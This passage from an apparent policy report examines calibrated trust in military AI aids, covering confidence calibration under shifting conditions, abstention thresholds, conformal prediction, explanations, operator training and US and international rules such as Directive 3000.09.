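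A human analyst can at least see that cloud covers the picture and disregard a high confidence figure. This is harder when the damage is subtle or the analyst sees only the label. Enemies could also exploit the display. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* that an attacker might degrade an aid's recommendations without changing the information that operators use to judge its reliability.

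Some corrections may help. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that standard recalibration of image models worked under mild shifts, but became ineffective as the shift grew and could be worse than no recalibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that adding a small set of images of unfamiliar kinds of objects to the recalibration data significantly improved calibration under shift. A set about a tenth the size of the ordinary one was usually a good compromise. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected models trained on photographs had calibration errors above 55% when classifying sketches, and a new method often reduced these to below 15%. Even an error of 15 points could mean that a label marked "90%" is right 75% of the time, which is worse than the operator's own eyes in the snow example.

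### Language models' stated confidence

Language models can state their confidence in words or as a percentage, but small ones do this badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters that are simply asked for a percentage give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Larger models give much more reliable confidence figures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact wording in books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. It scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five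 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest from its maker, so an update can make confidence figures less reliable. Newer models have since replaced several of the 15, and one volunteer is a weak human baseline.

Good calibration on short questions does not guarantee it on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its stated chances on the 87 suitable problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

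Part of the gap probably comes from how the list was made. A forecaster that keeps only the problems that look easy will collect many whose difficulty it has underestimated, so the model might have been less overconfident about someone else's list. The forecasts were still informative, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its figures to choose where to start, while treating "80%" as closer to one in three.

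An officer who asks a language model for assessments may be able to use its confidence to rank them by how likely they are to be correct. But converting that ranking into probabilities requires data on similar questions whose outcomes have been checked, and the conversion may fail when the questions change.

### Withholding doubtful answers

An aid can also withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold and leave the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who worked out when avoiding an error is worth declining to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures the results by coverage, the share of cases the aid answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

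Suppose the vehicle classifier labels 1,000 images. It gives 500 of them a confidence of 97%, 200 a confidence of 90%, 100 a confidence of 75% and 200 a confidence of 45%, and each figure matches the share of those labels that are correct. The last two groups are the 300 snowy images. A person judges any image whose label the classifier withholds and is right 80% of the time.

| Classifier answers when confidence is at least | Coverage | Risk | Classifier's errors | Person's errors | Total errors |
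|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always) | 100% | 17% | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| 75% | 80% | 7.5% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% | 70% | 5% | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| 97% | 50% | 3% | 15 | 100 | 115 |

The strictest threshold makes the classifier most accurate but doesn't produce the fewest errors overall, because the person has to judge images that the classifier would have labelled better. If time is ignored, the classifier should answer whenever its confidence is higher than the person's accuracy, which is 80% here.

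Checking takes time, however. At 20 seconds an image, the 300 images withheld at the 90% threshold need 100 minutes of someone's attention. Let *c* be the classifier's confidence, *h* the person's accuracy, *L* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of one check. The classifier should answer when its expected loss is lower than the person's:

(1 − c)L < R + (1 − h)L, which is the same as c > h − R/L

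If a check is a tenth as bad as an error, the limit drops from 80% to 70%, so the classifier should also label the images marked "75%".

Real systems can often keep their error rate low only by declining to answer many questions. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) cites earlier results in which a system that answers questions about images could keep its error rate to 1% only by answering fewer than 7.5% of them. A selector trained to decide which questions to answer raised that share to about 15.6%.

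Better confidence signals can improve the trade-off between how many questions an aid answers and how often it is wrong. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having a small language model check its own answers cut its error rate on one test from 36.9% to 27.1% when it answered 80% of the questions. At a 10% error rate, it could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. On a second test, the gain was much smaller, and a simpler signal based on the model's internal probabilities did better.

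Training also affects whether a model guesses or abstains. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), scoring mistakes and abstentions alike encourages guessing, because a guess might be right. Penalising mistakes more than abstentions changes that incentive. In the paper's experiments, a separate selector increased coverage and reduced risk on one set of questions, but the study did not establish that this would hold on others.

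Abstention depends on the confidence figures, so it works poorly when those figures are wrong. If the classifier marks every snowy image "90%", a 90% threshold withholds nothing and all 170 errors get through. Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem with their satellite images. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the damage increased, because the models made too many of their errors with high confidence.

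### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the main practical problem as choosing a threshold that keeps risk within a limit while letting the model answer as many questions as possible. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting such thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. The simplest version returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one.

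Suppose engineers want a classifier to return a set of labels that contains the right one at least 95% of the time. They take 99 images with verified labels that the classifier was not trained on, and score each image as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a higher score means a worse result. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit. For a new image, the classifier scores every possible label the same way and returns those with scores no higher than the limit.

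The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the other 99. If it does, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds however poor the classifier is, because a poor classifier returns larger sets.

The argument holds only if the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. This assumption breaks when a unit moves from desert to snow or an enemy learns where the classifier fails.

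The 95% is also an average. The sets could contain the right label 99% of the time in clear weather and about 86% in snow, which gives 95% overall if 30% of the images show snow. If that share rises to 80%, the overall figure falls to about 88%. Engineers can set a separate limit for each kind of weather, but they need checked images of each kind and a reliable way to tell which kind a new image shows.

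The 95% guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases where the aid gives a definite answer. Suppose the only labels are "military" and "civilian", and the classifier returns both for 40 images in 100. Those 40 results must include the right label, so all the errors fall among the other 60. If there are five errors in total, 8.3% of the definite answers are wrong, even though the method meets its guarantee. An officer who heard "95% guaranteed" would trust those answers too much. Some methods instead control the error rate among the answers given, but they too need assumptions connecting the test data to the conditions of use.

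### When explanations help

An explanation might be more informative than a number, because users may be able to check the reasoning. In the soldier-detection experiments, an explanation raised reliance whether or not it was warranted. In the Israeli study, more detail closed the gap in approval, but the study did not test whether people judged better. A useful explanation has to make people follow more good advice and reject more bad advice.

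Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them.

| What people saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
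|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved both rates, so people were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones rather than just accepting more of them. The group that saw explanations was also the only one to beat the 60% it could have scored by always following the AI, but it still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

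The result was different in an experiment in which 100 people solved visual puzzles, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. People who read the AI's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

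Readers can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question, but checking a description of a visual pattern may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. However, ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote those for the puzzles, so the quality of the explanations may account for some of the difference.

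Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a third experiment, 27 people solved the visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, however, found that explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

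When military software labels a vehicle a tank, an analyst could check a picture with the turret marked more easily than a paragraph explaining the label. Even a good explanation is hard to check if the analyst cannot see the original image.

### Making people look first

Designers can also require users to commit to a judgement, or examine the evidence, before they see the aid's answer. Such steps are often called cognitive forcing. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which users calibrated their trust better when they had to assess the system critically. *First Impressions* (2026) cites another in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in a diabetes prediction task.

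People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may cling to their first answers. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment answered first, then saw advice from an AI they knew had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was that accurate on these puzzles, they closed only about a third of the gap between their own accuracy and the AI's. In the experiment with 100 people, who saw the AI's answer from the start, even the lowest-scoring group with AI closed about four-fifths of the gap. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and puzzles, but it suggests that answering first protects people from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice.

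Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well people judge themselves. Each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but these participants rated their confidence at 3.66 and got 37% of the puzzles right. *Are You Really Sure?* likewise found that people whose self-confidence did not match their accuracy relied on the AI wrongly more often, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate.

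Looking first also takes time. Ten seconds is a sixth of the minute that an air-defence operator may have, and for an analyst with 300 images it adds 50 minutes. In a search task that Lebiere and colleagues describe, an automated arrow pointed to the target immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. If a wrong arrow wastes *w* seconds, the automated arrow wastes 0.3*w* seconds on average, so waiting for the commander's arrow saves time only if *w* is more than about 17 seconds. By the same reasoning, a compulsory check makes sense for approving a planned strike but much less sense for responding to an incoming missile.

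Designers could reserve these steps for the cases that need them. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people who received a prompt only when they were relying too much or too little did better than people who saw the system's performance continuously. But to send such prompts, the software needs a measure of its current accuracy, and often nobody has one for a learned aid in a new place.

### Practising on the aid's failures

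Training can show users the aid's mistakes before those mistakes matter. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback on each practice question and on the AI's overall performance. With this help, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, up from 26%.

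The users did not make better decisions overall. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but also rejected its correct advice more often. They seem to have treated its exaggerated confidence as a reason to doubt its answers, although 70% of those answers were correct. It would have been better to treat a stated confidence of 80% as 70%.

Telling people about an aid's limits can help them judge when to rely on it. In one driving experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues review, explaining what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. Results for feedback on performance were mixed. People who saw a system's reliability fall from perfect to 80% judged it less reliable than people who had seen 80% throughout, so trainees who practise only on successes may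 overreact to the first failure.

Trainers also have to decide how many failures to show. An operator who spends ten seconds on each label sees 360 in an hour. If the aid is right 95% of the time, only 18 of them are wrong, too few to teach its weaknesses in 32 kinds of situation. Trainers could make half the practice labels wrong, giving 180 failures, but trainees might then expect the same failure rate in the field and reject good labels. Trainees would need to practise recognising failures and separately learn how rare they are in the field.

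### Using the aid only where someone has tested it

An institution can instead set the conditions in which its people may use the aid. For example, the army can switch the vehicle classifier off when it snows. Operators then do not have to judge how far to trust it in snow, and a false "90%" cannot mislead them. Designers of self-driving cars call such a set of permitted conditions an operational design domain.

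The job of finding the aid's weaknesses passes to the testers, who have far more resources than any operator but cannot test everything. An aid that has passed tests in darkness and tests with distant cameras may still fail when a distant camera films at night. Success in good conditions is also a poor guide to performance in bad ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 models by calibration on clean pictures and again under moderate cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. The best-calibrated model in cloud was only average with blurred images. None of the 152 papers they examined that presented models for satellite and aerial images reported how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, so a military buyer would have to test that itself.

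A ban also treats all users alike, although even in snow the classifier would help someone who could otherwise only guess. If the army bans the classifier in fog only because nobody has tested it there, and it would have been right 90% of the time, the ban itself causes disuse.

Such rules are easy to follow only when users can see that conditions have changed. Anyone can see snow, but they may not notice that a sensor has started to degrade or that the enemy has a new kind of truck. Lehmann and colleagues found that the models' confidence could not reveal the shift. They suggest measuring instead how far a model's internal response to an image lies from its responses to the training images. Detectors of this kind exist, including TARDIS, a detector for satellite images that its makers tested on 17 kinds of shift. But the internal responses of the models pretrained on satellite and aerial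 images changed less when the images were damaged, so a detector may have a weaker signal in those models.

A detector also produces false alarms, and these will outnumber the correct ones when images from untested conditions are rare. The share of images flagged is more informative than any single flag. If the detector flags 90% of images from untested conditions and 2% of ordinary ones, it would flag about 2% of all images on a normal day and about 46% if half came from untested conditions. Someone at headquarters could notice that jump within an hour, even if no analyst could tell which flags were correct. Headquarters would then have to decide whether to switch the aid off mid-operation, when there may be too few analysts to judge the images without it.

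## What do military policies ask for?

Armed forces set written policies on who may use an automated aid, how those people must train and what testing must come first. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, covers two classes of weapon. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may first find, track and rank potential targets.

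### Human judgement and training in the American directive

Developers must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping it from 2012 without clarifying it. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. As an article in War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not require a "human in the loop", and its drafters left those words out on purpose. A commander might therefore exercise judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, and let the weapon select individual targets.

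The training requirements are more concrete. The military services must certify that operators have trained in what a system can do, and must keep reviewing that training so that operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Someone who knew an aid's limits that well would resemble Operator C.

The directive requires less of the display. Interfaces must give "transparent feedback on system status", but a console can show that a classifier is running normally without showing that it is right only 55% of the time in the current weather. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the system's technology and data sources and get an explanation of them. Paul Scharre, annotating the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), noted that this requirement was new and connected it to deep learning,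 which often lacks transparency. However, explanations do not always improve reliance, as the soldier-detection experiments showed.

Much of the software now under debate seems to fall outside these rules, because the directive applies only to weapons. Maven, for example, recommends targets to people, who then order strikes with separate weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

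Even among weapons, the strictest review applies to those that leave operators the fewest decisions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, when they verify that training and interfaces allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review and go through ordinary procurement, presumably because a person still chooses the targets. But that person is a good safeguard only if they rely on the software's suggestions about as much as they should.

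### Automation bias in international texts

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a set of political commitments with no legal force. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. They quote its Provision G, under which states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do. The training should enable them to make informed judgements in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

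A UN group of governmental experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues also quote, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Read literally, the "or" would let a state detect automation bias without correcting or mitigating it. Later drafts may word this differently.

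British policy puts more weight on control. In a 2024 report quoted in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), the Ministry of Defence says that "meaningful human control" works through "context-appropriate human involvement" and needs to be considered throughout a system's life. Lushenko complains that people use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably, and that nobody is sure how to measure either. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines.

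NATO's strategy also includes a principle of "bias mitigation", which concerns unfair or unintended bias in AI applications and their data. The American principle that AI should be "equitable" likewise concerns bias in the AI. A system could fully satisfy both principles even if its users accepted all of its output.

### Justified confidence

Policy writers often ask for "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning confidence based on evidence such as testing. The directive requires that testing, training and doctrine together provide "sufficient confidence", for example by showing that a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt to it. Unlike calibrated trust, justified confidence depends on the evidence for a claim about the aid, regardless of what the operator believes.

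Suppose testers check 400 labels that a classifier produced in the conditions where the army will use it, and find that 380 are right. This is good evidence that about 95% of its labels are right, give or take two points. An operator who has never heard of the test and expects only 60% of the labels to be right is badly calibrated, although the army's confidence is justified. Another operator, who expected 95% before the test because a salesman gave that figure, was calibrated by luck and had no justification for being confident.

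The evidence can also go out of date while everyone's trust stays the same, for example when a unit moves from desert to snow. The directive partly deals with this. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, its data inputs and how people use it. But the stated purpose of any retesting is to ensure the weapon still avoids unintended engagements and resists interference, so a change that made it miss more real targets might not prompt a retest.

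Lushenko writes that some experts conflate trust with justified confidence, and "calibrated trust" is also used loosely. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives it will perform reliably, and notes that some scholars call this calibrated trust. By that definition, an operator who uses an aid in the mistaken belief that it is reliable has calibrated trust. Lee and See's definition rules this out because it requires trust to match what the aid can actually do.

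In October 2023, Lushenko gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems for strategic decisions, varying features such as precision, human control and oversight. The officers trusted systems more when they had international oversight. Their extra trust is reasonable if overseers catch faults, but the survey measured only attitudes, so it cannot show whether the overseen systems deserved it.

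Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that engineers define trustworthy AI by technical assurance and lawyers by explainability and accountability, but that in combat what matters is whether soldiers will use it. Plummer therefore wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production. Some of the proposed questions concern performance, such as whether a system works with poor communications and how badly it fails, and would produce useful evidence. But a test of trust alone would approve a poor aid that operators liked and block a good one that they had stopped trusting after a few absurd mistakes.

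### What changed in 2026

American policy moved towards faster adoption of military AI in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The same month, the Pentagon announced a strategy to speed up adoption and put AI into all military functions (Machi, 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*).

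A contract that permits "any lawful use" can allow uses for which nobody has tested the model. This is in tension with the directive's principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. The two do not strictly conflict, because the principle covers testing, not contract terms, but each new use still needs its own evidence.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The memorandum covers all AI in national security, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It requires testing and asks for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which are all properties of the system. It also orders a curriculum to teach personnel about AI's capabilities and limitations.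 The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. If the officers Lushenko studied are typical, the Pentagon could lose some of its own people's trust as a result.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter a week later that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons and, separately, by the recommendations of decision-support systems. In late July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the American rules.

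Congress may also put some of the rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, but does not explain in detail what human judgement would look like.

### Who has to be calibrated?

The directive's training rules apply to operators and commanders, and Provision G applies to people who use AI or approve its use. Neither sets a similar standard for the people who buy it, although their mistakes can affect everyone else. Suppose a procurement office accepts a developer's accuracy figure of 95%, measured on clear-weather pictures, and puts it in the training manual. Every operator will then be certified after learning a figure that is wrong for snow. Justified confidence is the more useful standard for buyers, because they can demand the test data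 and ask where the pictures came from.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that AI in military decision-making needs trust among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. Members of the public cannot calibrate their trust by watching a classified system at work, so they can only judge whether the people vouching for it have shown any evidence.

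### What could an inspector check?

An inspector can easily check whether a service has certified its operators and reviewed its training. The directive also has a Pentagon official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for weapons, but it has no equivalent threshold for the people using them. Provision G doesn't define how much automation bias is too much.

The inspector could plant known errors in an exercise. Suppose an aid marks 1,000 vehicles as targets, 950 of them correctly, and three units decide which to accept. Accepting a wrong target is counted as either three or ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine one.

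| Unit | Wrong targets accepted | Genuine targets rejected | Loss at 3 to 1 | Loss at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 45 | 0 | 135 | 450 |
| Checks and often overrules | 10 | 190 | 220 | 290 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The third unit does worst at both ratios, but an inspector who counted only accepted errors, as a rule against automation bias suggests, would rank it best. The first unit does better than the second when a wrong target is less than about 5.4 times as bad as a missed one, and worse above that. The inspector therefore needs the commander's ratio to decide which unit has failed, and neither the directive nor Provision G gives one.

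Incident reports to Congress would have the same blind spot as accident inquiries, since disuse rarely produces an incident.

### Why the texts worry mostly about over-reliance

Provision G and the UN wording name automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues offer a psychological explanation, based on research that has consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. This tendency may explain why the drafters left out the second error, but it doesn't justify the omission.

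One better reason is that states negotiate these texts partly to protect one another's soldiers and civilians. When an army ignores its own good software, the harm falls mostly on that army, so it already has a motive to fix the problem. The law of war also restricts attacks far more than it requires them. And the American texts of 2026 show that a government can push its forces to use AI without any international agreement.

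A push for adoption is a poor remedy for disuse because it encourages people to use an aid even when they would do better without it. An officer who hears warnings about automation bias and calls for faster adoption still has no way to decide whether to follow the recommendation on the screen.

Disuse can also harm the people these texts are meant to protect. An officer who had learned to ignore Maven's detections might have ignored the shepherd it spotted in the drone video. Lushenko notes that sceptical personnel may intervene in an AI's decisions so constantly that they lose its benefits. The experiments on military tasks found disuse as well as misuse. Kahn and colleagues think aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, although their example, the *Vincennes*, is weak.

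The directive is more balanced than the international wording in one respect, because its definition of failure states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That sentence is about weapons, but drafters could write a similar one about the people who use them. Even if they treated a wrong strike as ten times worse than a missed target, they could still ask states to measure both errors.

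## Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Directive 3000.09 and Provision G both call for armies to teach people what their aids can and cannot do. Both rest on the assumption that people use an aid better when their trust matches its capability. The experiments that come closest to testing this assumption have mostly found weak links between trust and use, or between trust and results.

### Trust ratings and actual use

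For the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the software prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

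A 10% increase in aviators' use of the automation went with about one extra point in their task score. But how long they left it on was not related to their general tendency to trust automation, which they reported beforehand, or to their trust in this particular automation, which they reported after each trial. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

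The type of task mattered much more. Without being prompted, aviators handed over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

The aviators could have been sensible to use the automation equally at both levels of reliability, even though this may look like poor resolution. An aviator with three other jobs might do a task worse than automation that is 70% reliable, and should then switch it on in every trial. Ranes and colleagues similarly suggest that aviators may have considered both levels good enough.

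The study may also have missed a link between trust and use because it was small. If people's general tendency to trust had a correlation of 0.3 with their use of automation, a simple comparison of 17 people would miss it about four times in five. Another possible reason is that the researchers did not ask how confident the aviators were in their own skill. In Lee's 1992 experiments with the simulated pasteuriser, trust and self-confidence together accounted for most of the variation in use.

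*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), a paper for a military training conference, did find a link between trust and behaviour. Its 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the military, used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, and every three minutes the suggestions switched between good and poor. A poor one might send a drone through smoke. Participants pressed keys during the mission to raise or lower a trust score between 1 and 5.

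Participants accepted more suggestions without reading them when their trust score was high, but trust scores had no meaningful correlation with how well the missions went. One likely reason is that participants read 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding. Someone who reads a suggestion can reject a bad one whatever they think of the software, so trust has little chance to affect the result.

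Despite its title, the paper measured trust ratings, not calibration. The ratings barely changed with the quality of the suggestions. In the first three minutes of a mission, they averaged 2.98 when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Participants who started a mission with poor suggestions later rejected more of the good ones, which fits Lee and See's view that trust lags behind a machine's performance.

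### When does calibration change a decision?

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) studied calibration itself in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, using an aid whose reliability varied between 80% and 95%. People whose trust matched the aid's reliability more closely were hardly any better at the task or at catching the aid's failures.

This is less surprising given how accurate the person is without the aid. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and thinks the aid is right 75% of the time in all conditions. They will always follow it. A perfectly calibrated person, who knows when its reliability is 80% and when it is 95%, will also always follow it, so the two will get the same score.

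The vehicle classifier was different, because in snow its reliability fell below the operator's own accuracy. An operator with accurate reliability figures for each kind of weather got 90.5% of the images right instead of 83%. Better knowledge of an aid helps only if it would change what somebody does. Learned aids may fall below their operators' accuracy more often than the aids in most of these experiments, because their reliability can drop so far in new conditions. Calibration could therefore matter more for them than Merritt and colleagues' result suggests.

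### People who know the figure and still fall short

Accurate information about an aid does not guarantee that people will use it well either. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether pictures of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid gave its answer before each picture. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every picture participants learned whether they had answered correctly.

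In the first experiment, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. The table shows roughly how participants did in that experiment, and how a person with the same unaided skill would have done with other strategies, assuming the person's errors were independent of the aid's.

| How the person uses the aid | Pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% |
| Flips a coin whenever they disagree with it | 89% |
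| What participants did | 90% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
| Makes the best use of its answers | 95% |
| Makes the best use of its answers and strength figures | 96% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done better by following it every time, and better still by overruling it only when they had strong evidence. An aid that is right 93% of the time gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of its answer. If its answer is "orange", a person should say "blue" only when the picture looks at least 13 times as likely to come from a mostly blue sample as from a mostly orange one. Participants leaned towards the aid's answers, but by much less than this.

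The strength figures seem to have made no difference. In the second experiment, people who received only "orange" or "blue" gained as much from the aid as people who also saw a number such as 2.14. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment didn't close the gap either. Part of the problem may have been that participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people made good use of confidence figures they could interpret.

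Bartlett and McCarley did not measure trust, so participants may not have believed the 93% figure. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection. But if people can be told an aid's reliability, see the outcome of every decision and still underestimate it, a briefing on its capabilities is unlikely to be enough.

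Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that 85% and 96% reliable aids improved people's judgements, although people often use such aids poorly. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues attribute the shortfall in their own experiment partly to people not relying more on an aid as it improves or as the task gets harder.

A face-matching experiment, reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave similar results. People decided whether two faces matched with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. The researchers calculated each person's trust in the system minus their self-confidence, and people with a higher score gained more from the system's help, with a moderate correlation of 0.32. Yet even those who trusted the system did worse with its help than the system would have done alone.

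Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, which Lushenko cites. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the people and to gain accuracy when the people were better.

This doesn't mean an army should leave the decision to the software. The person is there partly for conditions in which the software does worse than it did in testing, and experiments with a fixed error rate don't include such conditions. The law or the rules of engagement may also require a person to decide. In that case the useful comparison is between a person with the aid and the same person without it, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants did better with the aid.

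Conversely, people's decisions sometimes follow an aid's reliability while their stated trust does not. Holland and colleagues found this and suspected that feedback might help people calibrate. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a 2025 experiment that gave people immediate feedback on their aided performance while the aid's reliability rose or fell. Their accuracy followed the aid's reliability, but their trust still did not. An army that judged its training by trust questionnaires would have thought the feedback useless, and could have approved training that improved the ratings without changing decisions.

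### What else makes people rely on an aid?

Workload is one influence on whether people use automation. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted and 16 when they did not.

However, using the automation was not associated with lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so it didn't feel like a relief. It may also have reduced their workload, but if they switched it on mostly when they were busy, the two effects would offset each other. Researchers could separate these effects by randomizing when the automation is available.

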